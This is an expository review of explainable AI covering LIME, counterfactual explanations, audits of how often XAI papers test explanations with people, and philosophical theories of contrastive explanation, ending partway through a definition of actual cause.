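# Who decides what counts as a good explanation in explainable AI, and what the social sciences say about explanation

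## Explainable AI and the charge that researchers build it for themselves

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) refers to research and tools meant to let people understand why an AI system produced an output. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its conclusions, and researchers wrote a good deal about explanation in the 1980s, when many AI systems followed rules written by people. Interest then declined, but returned in the 2010s with models that learn from data. Such a model can contain millions of interdependent variables, and often even the people who trained it cannot tell from inspecting it why it gave a particular answer.

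A common response is a post-hoc explanation, in which a second program examines the finished model and produces an account of what it did. Since 2017, critics inside the field have complained that researchers use their own intuition to decide what goes into that account and what form it takes, although other people have to use the result.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model turns down a woman who earns £30,000 a year. The bank could explain the refusal to her in at least three ways.

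A *feature attribution* scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. Hers might attribute 40 per cent of the decision against her to income, 30 to existing debts and 15 to a short spell in her present job (the figures are invented). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a popular algorithm for producing such scores. LIME would make thousands of altered copies of her application and run each one through the bank's model. It would then fit a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs, with the copies most like the original counting most, and use the weights in that sum as the explanation.

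LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). *f* is the bank's model, π measures how close each copy is to the real application, L is *g*'s error in imitating *f* on the nearby copies, and Ω penalises complexity. In practice, the penalty caps the number of features *g* may use, because people can't take in hundreds of weights. Ribeiro and colleagues fixed the cap at a constant and left other values to future work.

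A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different in the input for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give roughly this example: a bank refused an applicant a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000, with every other input unchanged. This explanation reveals little about how the model works, which helps the bank protect its trade secrets.

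Many counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a refused loan applicant who would have qualified either with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings, or with a job that paid $500 more a week. The more helpful explanation is the one whose change would be easier for the applicant, which the bank may well not know. Other counterfactuals describe changes nobody can make. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, imagines an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger, which would not help the applicant get the loan but might help a great deal in court.

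An *example-based explanation* points to similar past cases. The bank might describe an earlier customer with nearly the same income and debts who fell behind on the repayments. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) presents a demonstration of this that IBM's researchers built for loan officers. The screen lists past customers who resemble the applicant, highlights the features that match, and shows how each of them repaid.

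For images, the equivalent of a feature attribution is a saliency map, a copy of the picture that highlights the regions that contributed most to the model's answer.

People subject to automated decisions react quite differently to these forms of explanation. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed 19 people in a British city a series of fictional automated decisions, including loan refusals, with explanations in several styles. One participant approved of a refusal that named the extra income needed to reverse it, because it left the applicant with alternatives, but objected to an explanation by similar case, because one person's failure proves nothing about the next. Another participant found the exact figures in some explanations arbitrary and "mean". Nobody could have predicted these objections from the mathematics of the methods.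 However, a study of 19 volunteers judging invented cases cannot show how common such reactions are, and in two larger online experiments the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same people saw several styles side by side.

### Developer, user, person affected

At least three parties have a stake in the refused loan. The *developer* built the model. The *user*, here the loan officer, works with the model's output but did not build it. The *person affected* is the applicant, who may never see the system.

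In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), Arya, Bellamy and colleagues work through a loan case of this sort and match explanation methods to people. A loan officer who has to accept or reject the model's recommendation can compare the applicant with similar ones. A refused applicant wants to know the few factors she could change. A developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident in order to improve it. Bank executives and regulators care less about any single applicant than about whether the model behaves sensibly overall. They need a *global* explanation, which covers the whole model, while the applicant needs a *local* one, which covers her case. The two can differ. Górski points out that a model may give income half the weight across all cases while credit history decides a particular one.

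Users also have to judge when to follow an AI system. *Over-reliance* means following it when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of each. In the example of under-reliance, a credit officer receives the 20 most important features from SHAP, another popular attribution method. The officer does not understand the numbers, believes that only income matters, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. In the example of over-reliance, a doctor follows bad treatment advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believed. An explanation that simply makes people trust the system more will reduce under-reliance but make over-reliance worse.

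The applicant's position is different because she has no recommendation to accept or reject. Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation could help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. A developer looking for bugs doesn't need an explanation for any of these purposes.

### The charge

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and not for the intended users. They warned in their subtitle of "inmates running the asylum", a phrase they took from the software designer Alan Cooper. In *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* (2004), Cooper blamed poor software design on programmers making the design decisions, and making them for people like themselves. An account of the book on itbusiness.ca describes a conflict of interest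 between programmers, who want the programming to be smooth and easy, and users, who want the operation to be. Cooper had made the argument earlier in the summary of a keynote talk (Cooper, 1999), where he compared the situation to building contractors telling the architects where to put the windows.

Miller and colleagues put the AI researcher in the programmer's place. In a longer review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) argued that the experts who understand the models best are badly placed to judge what is useful to a lay person. For example, someone who knows how LIME works takes "income, 40 per cent" as a statement about a simple approximation that holds only near one application. The applicant may well take it to mean that 40 per cent more income would have got her the loan. The expert will have trouble noticing the ambiguity because they see only one meaning.

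Researchers and lay people also tend to want different things from explanations. Wachter and colleagues observed in 2017 that machine-learning researchers had mainly focused on debugging and on approximations that programmers or researchers could use. Górski reports that lawyers were shown text in which such methods had marked the fragments most relevant to the model's decision. The lawyers were unsure what to make of it because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument.

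The analogy has limits, because developers are also a legitimate audience for explanations, and a researcher who designs a debugging aid for other researchers knows first-hand what they need. Experts can also check whether an explanation is true of the model, which an applicant cannot do. So the charge is strongest when the explanation is meant for a user or a person affected and the researcher has consulted neither.

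It also runs together three claims:

1. Researchers choose explanations by intuition.
2. Their intuition is a poor guide to what helps other people.
3. Social science, and tests with people, would do better.

These claims need different evidence. One can check whether researchers rely on intuition by looking at what their papers cite and whom they test, and Miller and colleagues supported that claim with a small count of articles. But intuition could still lead a field to good explanations. Showing that it misleads requires experiments in which people get no benefit from the explanations researchers favour. Even if intuition does mislead, psychology may not do better, because findings about how people explain things to each other may not carry over to the output of a statistical model. Only a direct comparison could settle which works better. The proposed remedy has two parts, reading social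 science and testing on people, and a researcher can adopt one without the other.

Miller and colleagues themselves give LIME as an example. They call the work remarkable and note that Ribeiro and colleagues used a series of behavioural experiments to develop their own understanding of how people evaluate explanations, rather than building on social science.

In one of those experiments, crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The worse classifier scored higher on the standard test, with 94.0 per cent accuracy against 88.6, because it relied on incidental features of the dataset such as message headers and authors' names. On fresh web pages its accuracy was 57.3 per cent, against 69.0 for the other classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues ran each version of the experiment with 100 workers, and found that people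 who saw the explanations were good at picking the classifier that would do better on new text.

In another experiment, 27 graduate students looked at a deliberately bad model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before they saw LIME's explanations, 10 of them trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

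This is evidence that an explanation designed without any psychology can help people, but the tasks tested were choosing between classifiers and catching a bad one. These are a developer's tasks, even when crowd workers perform them. A refused applicant has only one decision in front of her and no other model to choose. The evidence is also limited because the students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning and the husky test had no comparison group.

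Miller and colleagues also concede that not every XAI paper needs a human study. They accept automatic stand-ins as a valid way to evaluate explanations, especially early in a method's development, and they consider purely computational problems worth studying in their own right. They are left with the fairly modest, practical argument that many researchers cannot run a series of experiments like LIME's, and that existing research on human explanation is a sound place for those researchers to start.

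### Three levels of evaluation

How much we can learn from testing an explanation depends on who takes part and what they have to do. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation in the field relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it.

*Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors making diagnoses. In the loan case, officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanations, and the researcher would compare their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people would help with the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the system serves its purpose.

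*Human-grounded* evaluation still tests explanations on people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can replace specialists. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The researcher gets more participants for less money and can control distractions such as time pressure. However, the simplified task may leave out whatever made the real one hard. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the LIME work as a good example of this level.

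*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property, such as a small number of features, as a proxy for a good explanation and shows that a new method scores well on it. This suits immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once someone has validated the type of model with people. Without that step, the proxy rests only on the researcher's intuition. A researcher who optimises for lists of six features, assuming they are understandable, is deciding for the applicant what she can understand.

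### The charge repeated

The complaint persisted as the field grew. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), a group of seventeen XAI scholars and practitioners, wrote in the preprint of *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that the interests of researchers arguably drive XAI research more than the needs of applications do, and they quoted the line about the inmates with approval. In the journal version a year later, the group softened this to "much" XAI research. Two of the seventeen, David Martens and Foster Provost, had written one of the articles that Miller and colleagues examined in 2017 and found to involve neither social science nor tests on people, so this is partly the field criticising itself. The group still bases its claim on long experience and offers no new count of papers. It calls for substantial fieldwork on what explanations people need in practice and how well XAI research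 matches those needs.

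## How often XAI papers consult or test people, and why so few do

To check whether researchers choose explanations by intuition, several groups have counted how often XAI papers draw on social science or test explanations on people. Their figures for tests on people range from less than 1 per cent of papers to nearly 30 per cent. Much of that gap comes from how each group found its papers.

### The workshop reading list

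Miller and colleagues did a small count using the 23 articles on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They left out one survey of psychology and scored the other 22. The organisers had asked the research community for suggestions, but Miller and colleagues submitted none, so they could not have biased the list in their own favour. They judged 17 of the articles to be about explainable AI.

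Each article received two scores. An article scored 1 for its use of social science if it cited work on human explanation based on behavioural experiments, and 2 if it also built an algorithm on such work. It scored 1 for validation if its own evaluation used data from behavioural studies of people, and 0 if not. Three of the 17 articles were reviews or position papers with nothing to validate. Of the other 14, four, including the LIME paper, had tested on people.

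The paper's text gives the number of on-topic articles that cited social science as four, but its table gives five. Only one scored 2, and it was a survey that introduced no new method.

Miller and colleagues called the exercise merely illustrative, and with only 14 articles, one article changes the result by seven percentage points. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) wrongly state that none of the articles included any empirical testing, although Miller and colleagues' table shows four that did.

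### Why one audit found 22 per cent and another 0.7

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched for words such as "explain" and "interpret" in the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They then read the papers and kept the 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model. In 33 per cent of these, the only evidence was a few examples that looked reasonable and may have been hand-picked. Quality of explanations was measured in 58 per cent, and 22 per cent included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, about 16, involved experts in the field of application. Over the years, the share of papers that measured explanation quality rose slightly, while the share that included a user study stayed at around 20 per cent.

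The papers with only anecdotal evidence support the charge most directly, because in those the researchers' own eye was the only test.

Suh and colleagues searched much more widely. They worked with a librarian for three months on searches of Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a near equivalent. A second search kept only the 253 whose title or abstract also had a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each paper, and they excluded 16 as off topic. In 128 of the remaining 237, the researchers had tested their explanations on people. That is 54 per cent of the 237 and 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254. Suh had expected 30 or 40 per cent, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

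The second search could miss many tests with people because its word list does not include "study". It would not match an abstract that says "we ran a user study with 40 doctors", and "user study" is a very common name for this kind of test. It would also miss any paper that leaves its human test out of the abstract. The article states that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 papers that do not mention people validate their explanations, but nobody on the team read the other 18,001 papers, which are the ones this claim covers.

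So 0.7 per cent is a minimum. Suh and colleagues accept that their criteria are imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7 per cent. Other reviews suggest that the error is large. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024) covers 158 user studies of recommender systems alone, and *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) covers more than 200 across XAI. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 that met fairly strict criteria. Some of these studies would fall outside the 18,254 papers, but the total must be far higher than 128.

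However, the figure of 22 per cent is probably too high for the literature as a whole, because it describes papers that introduced a new method at a selective conference. Scopus also holds many papers whose authors applied an existing method to a problem of their own, and these authors seem to test less. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) examined 187 application papers that called their models explainable and referred to LIME or SHAP. Of these, 81 per cent included no evaluation of the explanations, with or without people. Of the 102 papers that simply used the SHAP library, 10 included an evaluation.

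Both figures can therefore be correct, since one is the rate among selected papers that somebody read and the other is the lowest possible rate among all papers with the right keywords. The true share for the whole literature is presumably somewhere in between. If it were 20 per cent, about 3,650 of the 18,254 papers would contain a human test and the search would have found only one in 29 of them, which seems too few even for a search that didn't include the word "study".

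Suh and colleagues also checked whether papers that cited the original complaint, by Miller and colleagues, were more likely to include tests with people. Eleven of their 253 papers cited it, and six of those included such tests, about the same rate as the rest. Eleven papers are too few to show whether reading the complaint makes a difference.

### The 2026 audit

The most recent count, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, covers 617 explainability papers from recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where much of machine learning's core research appears. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. When they answered a random sample of 25 questions from across the papers by hand, they agreed with the model 88 per cent of the time.

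By this count, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 11 per cent reported a user study, while 56 per cent reported testing *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually did. The share with user studies ranged only from 9 to 11 per cent across conferences. In a smaller check, it was 19 per cent for papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20 per cent for papers from ACL, a language processing conference.

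| Audit | Papers | Who judged them | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 articles from a workshop reading list | the researchers | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers with new methods, 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | the researchers | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | a keyword search, then the researchers for 253 papers | at least 0.7% |
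| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers, 3 conferences, 2023 onwards | a language model | 11% |

The difference between 22 and 11 per cent may reflect which papers were sampled rather than a decline in testing. Nauta and colleagues included CVPR and ACL, where the rate is still about 20 per cent, among their twelve conferences, and they left out papers that introduced no method. The newer sample also includes a good deal of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism when its aim is scientific understanding, and some of it has no lay users to test. The safest conclusion is that tests on people were uncommon at these conferences in the 2010s and still are.

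### Who the participants are

Researchers who do test on people may choose the wrong participants or ask weak questions. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of their 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and that many did not disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. Many used college students when the intended users were doctors, pilots or security experts, and those that did find experts sometimes had only two or three. Some researchers only asked people whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

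Reviews differ on how often studies use domain experts. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) analysed 79 studies, of which 29 used domain experts, 33 used lay people and 17 used both. In *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on saliency maps, at least 62 per cent used lay people and only 9 per cent used domain experts. The figures differ partly because Peixoto and colleagues searched for evaluations with end users and dropped studies that tested only developers. Studies of saliency maps also tend to use everyday photographs that anyone can classify.

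XAI studies rarely include some groups of people. Peixoto and colleagues found just one study with participants who reported a visual impairment, even though the most popular methods present their results as charts or heatmaps. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* found that most of the roughly 200 studies it reviewed lacked diverse samples, showed no awareness that people in different cultures may want different explanations, and generalised too broadly from the people they tested.

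Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues screened more than 8,000 titles and abstracts and found 274 healthcare papers that appeared to evaluate explanations with users. When they read these papers in full, they found that 84 contained no user study. Another 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself, and 18 used participants without relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging predictions about breast cancer. The reviewers had let doubtful papers through the first round, so 84 in 274 is not a rate for the field, but it does show that abstracts often leave unclear whether a paper includes a user study.

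Reviews of particular medical specialties also vary. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found that clinicians or other experts had looked at the explanations in 46 per cent of the studies it reviewed. None of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* checked whether clinicians understood the explanations, but only two showed clinicians any explanation, and 15 did not mention explainability.

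Miller and colleagues proposed that researchers both draw on the social sciences and test explanations on people, but even those who do the testing mostly leave out the social sciences. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviews 97 papers that all evaluated explanations with people, and finds hardly any insights from cognitive or social science in them.

### What a count leaves open

This evidence supports the claim that researchers mostly rely on their own judgement, but it doesn't show that their judgement is poor. The audits record whether researchers ran a test but don't record how well the explanation did in it. They also count a careful experiment with radiologists the same as asking five students whether they like the output.

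Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project, and 76 per cent said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. This is weak evidence too, because people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer, and earlier research had found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

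### Why researchers decide alone

The usual explanation for the scarcity of user studies is cost. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, reports that 14 per cent of papers had user studies, with a median of 8 participants. Security analysts' time is expensive, so researchers often do their own qualitative analysis instead. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* likewise says that researchers rely on lay participants and simplified tasks because of the resources needed for tests with experts.

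Cost explains quite well why so few studies involve doctors or analysts. It explains less well why most papers have no participants at all, because many research groups can afford tests on crowd workers like those in the LIME paper. It explains even less well why a third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues read had only anecdotal evidence, because a computer can calculate simple measures of an explanation at almost no cost. Researchers in human-computer interaction also have to pay for participants, yet Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at that field's conferences. This suggests that the two communities expect different things of a paper.

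Machine learning researchers expect evidence to be a number that a program can compute. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes automatic evaluation as currently dominating the XAI literature. To test a feature attribution, for example, a researcher can delete the highest-ranked features one by one and measure how much the model's output changes. This requires no participants and gives a score that can be compared across methods. Papers that use such tests may also be easier to publish, but none of these audits measured this. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to start treating the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right, which suggests that many reviewers do not.

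Some researchers also prefer automatic tests on principle, and Nauta and colleagues collect several of their reasons. People tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so if a model has learned something absurd, participants may give a faithful explanation of it a low rating because it looks absurd. A small change of settings can also generate thousands of different explanations, too many to show to participants. And testing a rough idea on users too early can lead researchers to abandon it.

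These are good reasons to run automatic tests as well, but not to skip asking whether an explanation helps someone. Automatic tests can also reintroduce the researcher's intuition. In the papers that Nauta and colleagues audited, one of the two properties researchers measured most often was agreement with prior knowledge, which they typically checked by comparing the explanation with one that people expected. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a fraud detection study, found that common metrics did not match how well people made decisions.

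Another reason is that researchers think the explanation is obviously clear. Among the 109 papers without a human test, Suh and colleagues often found the claim, stated or implied, that an explanation was easy to understand because it was short or used natural language. They point out that even a short text in one's own language can be confusing. They don't say how many papers made the claim, so it is hard to judge how much this reason matters, but it is the closest example in the audits of researchers stating the intuition that Miller and colleagues accused them of relying on.

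Some researchers also argue that their models are explainable by design. They build models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules, and conclude that no test is necessary. Both Nauta and colleagues and Suh and colleagues encountered this argument. It has some merit with regard to faithfulness, because the model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does. But a reader can still struggle to follow the model, particularly if the list of rules is long. Some teams built their models with help from domain experts but never formally tested whether those experts understood the result.

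In the survey of practitioners, however, three of the nine people who used only models of this kind had run a user study, compared with four of the 34 who used other explanation methods. These numbers are tiny, but they don't suggest that people who work with readable models are especially reluctant to test them with users.

Finally, the first people to use explanations are often developers, as interviews with practitioners also show. *Explainable AI for HCI*, a review of 142 papers on XAI tools, found that AI experts used the common tools more often than novices did. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 62 per cent of the 34 respondents named machine-learning researchers and practitioners as an intended audience. Researchers know first-hand what this audience needs, so the lack of formal tests is more excusable than it looks from the raw counts.

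But it is an excuse only for explanations that stay among developers. Half of the same respondents also named experts in other fields as an audience, and 29 per cent named non-experts. When choosing a method, 53 per cent had gone by ease of implementation or quality of documentation, and 47 per cent by popularity. Only 12 per cent had run a user study, while 44 per cent said they had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users.

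## Theories of explanation as an answer to someone's question

The research on human explanation that XAI papers so seldom cite is large. For his review, Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and highlighted four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know:

1. Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another thing they had in mind.
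2. People select explanations, with some bias. They pick one or two causes out of a very large number and rarely expect to hear all of them.
3. Probabilities probably don't matter much. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50 per cent, because she wants a cause.
4. Explanations are social. One person passes knowledge to another and fits it to what the other already believes.

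The claims about selection and probability rely heavily on psychology experiments, while those about contrast and conversation draw more on philosophical argument about what an explanation is. Miller chose to focus on everyday explanations of particular facts, so his findings apply more to a refused applicant's question about her own case than to a regulator's question about the whole model.

### Explanation as deduction

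In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from laws. The explanation is a valid argument of the form

L₁, …, Lₙ, C₁, …, Cₖ ⊢ E

where the Ls are laws, the Cs are particular facts and E is a statement that the event happened. For example, mercury expands when it warms up, and the room became warmer, so the mercury in the thermometer rose.

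Almost any output of a computer model can be explained in roughly this way. The bank's formula takes the place of the laws, the applicant's details are the facts, and the refusal follows by arithmetic. But if the formula contains millions of numbers, a printout of the arithmetic would not help her understand the refusal.

Another problem philosophers found is that deductions can run in the wrong direction. When a galaxy moves away from us, its light shifts towards the red, and an astronomer can calculate either the speed from the shift or the shift from the speed. But the philosopher Lipton points out in *What Good Is an Explanation?* that the movement explains the shift, not the other way round.

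Lipton also objects to Hempel's idea that an explanation gives us a good reason to believe that the event occurred. If an honest expert tells you that your hard disk is badly fragmented, you have a good reason to believe it but still don't know why it happened. Similarly, telling a loan officer that the bank's model is right 95 per cent of the time gives the officer a reason to believe the model's recommendation, but does not explain the recommendation.

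Philosophers also disagreed about how to explain events that are merely probable. Hempel held that a hypothesis cannot explain an event if it gives the event a probability below 0.5. Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey replied that a hypothesis can explain an event even when it gives the event a very low probability, as Sober recounts in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*.

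As of 2017, some XAI articles still cited the deductive model. Miller and colleagues advised researchers to stop building on it because cognitive and social scientists no longer consider it a valid account of how people explain things.

### Fact and foil

Many philosophers instead based their theories of explanation on causes. For David Lewis, to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. In his example, the causes of a car crash include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, and the list could go on for ever. Lipton says he is unimpressed when students explain a late essay by starting with the Big Bang. A theory of explanation therefore has to account for why some causes explain an event and others don't.

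Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. The farmer explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official explains why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

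In a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", P is the *fact*, which happened, and Q is the *foil*, which did not. A *contrastive explanation* cites what makes the difference between them. People often leave the foil unsaid. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) discusses Bas van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" This could mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't throw the apple away, but not why he chose it over another fruit. It explains why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it only if we know that Satan wasn't hungry.

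"Why did you refuse my loan?" is just as ambiguous. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her when it approved a neighbour on the same salary, or why it refused her this year after lending to her last year. The bank may owe her a different answer in each case.

A foil is also easy to confuse with a counterfactual. The foil is an alternative *outcome*, while a counterfactual explanation describes an alternative *input*. In "we would have approved the loan if your income had been £45,000", approval is the foil and the higher income is the counterfactual.

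### The difference condition

According to Lipton's *difference condition*, a contrastive answer, which explains why P rather than Q, must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. For example, suppose Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, the syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, it does not explain the contrast, even though it caused Smith's paresis.

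The word "corresponding" makes Lipton's difference condition stricter than Lewis's earlier test, in which the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford, and explained this by the fact that Monash had invited him. Lipton supposes that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it could never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. It would fail the difference condition because Oxford's invitation corresponds to it.

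A contrastive answer can be much shorter than a full list of causes because it leaves out everything the fact and the foil share. Lipton once went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, even though it doesn't explain why he went out at all. The shorter answer can also be more useful. If a car is belching black smoke, the driver needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally. A complete deduction of the smoke would include many things that the engine needs in order to run, and a driver who removed one of them might stop the car.

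Some foils shorten the answer more than others. If a bank's model can only approve or refuse an application, asking why it refused "rather than approving me" excludes nothing, so every cause of the refusal remains relevant. The applicant narrows the question only if she compares her application with another, such as her neighbour's or her own from last year. Whatever the two applications have in common is then irrelevant, even if she doesn't know what that is.

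Miller suggests that the system could supply a default comparison if the person asking doesn't name one. A program that diagnoses glaucoma, for example, could compare the patient with a typical person who doesn't have it. This is sensible, but the developer then picks the comparison, and so decides which question the patient was asking.

Lipton admits that the condition is incomplete. He leaves open exactly what counts as a corresponding event and what to do when there are several differences, as there nearly always are.

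### Questions without a foil

Miller writes that people request only contrastive explanations. Some philosophers disagree, and Gijsbers reports that Lipton himself was agnostic about it. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose work Miller also reviews, accept "plain-fact" questions, which people typically ask out of curiosity. These questions call for an unbroken chain of causes rather than a difference between two cases.

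Gijsbers discusses an example from the philosophers Humphreys and Markwick. Someone who sees a sample of copper burn green may want to know why, without wondering why it wasn't red. A defender of foils can reply that the foil is any other colour or, if the questioner rejects that too, that the foil is the flame not being green. David-Hillel Ruben called this last reply "a tedious pleonasm", since "why did it happen rather than not?" adds nothing to "why did it happen?"

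Gijsbers proposes a way to reconcile the two sides. A person who refuses every foil is in effect asking for everything that made a difference to the event. Nobody can ever give that full explanation, but a contrastive explanation gives a fragment of it. Once both sides accept this, he argues, they disagree only about which of the two should be called an "explanation".

For XAI, it is enough that many questions have a foil, even if not all do, and that the right answer changes with the foil. How often users of AI systems have a foil in mind is an empirical question that philosophers cannot settle with examples.

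### Spiders, beetles and flies

Miller illustrates the theory with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. It relies on a simplified table of their features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
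| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose a user asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle". In the table, spiders and beetles differ in legs, eyes, compound eyes and wings. Neither has a stinger, so that feature is irrelevant. In Miller's example, the program mentions only that this animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The difference condition permits that answer but doesn't require it, because the number of wings would also satisfy the condition. If the user changes the foil to "bee", the missing stinger becomes relevant, and all five features differ.

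The effect is stronger with a picture of a fly:

| Question | Features that differ | Features that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Why fly rather than beetle? | eyes | legs, stinger, compound eyes, wings |
| Why fly rather than bee? | stinger, wings | legs, eyes, compound eyes |
| Why fly rather than spider? | legs, eyes, compound eyes, wings | stinger |

The picture and the label are the same in all three rows, but no single feature is enough to answer all three questions. Having six legs explains why the animal isn't called a spider, but beetles also have six legs, so it doesn't explain why the animal isn't called a beetle.

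A feature attribution instead divides a score among the features that produced it. Suppose the program scores each type by counting how many of its five features match the picture. For a picture of a fly, "fly" gets 5 points, "beetle" 4, "bee" 3 and "spider" 1. An attribution for the "fly" score gives each feature one point, or 20 per cent. This accurately shows where the score came from, but a user who suspected a beetle has to find the one feature that distinguishes a fly from a beetle among five that look equally important.

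The same scoring method can give a contrastive answer if somebody specifies the foil. A researcher could instead attribute the gap between the scores for "fly" and "beetle" to individual features. Legs, stinger, compound eyes and wings each add one point to both scores, so they cancel, and the one-point gap comes entirely from the number of eyes.

### Finding causes and explaining them

To apply the difference condition, we must already know what the causes are. For AI researchers who want a formal definition of a cause, Miller recommends the one by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It starts from a model *M*, made up of variables and equations that link them, and a context *u*, which fixes the values that come from outside the model.

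Take an invented rule. A bank refuses anyone whose income is below £45,000 and whose debts are above £5,000, and approves everyone else. The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. In the simplified form that Miller gives, a set of facts *C = c* is an *actual cause* of an outcome *E = e* if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** the cause and the outcome both really occurred. In symbols, (*M, u*) ⊨ *C = c* and *E = e*.
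- **AC2:** with some other value *c′* in place of *c*, the outcome would not have occurred. In symbols, (*M, u*) ⊨ [*C ← c′*] *E ≠ e*, where the arrow means setting *C* by hand and recalculating the rest.
- **AC3:** the set contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

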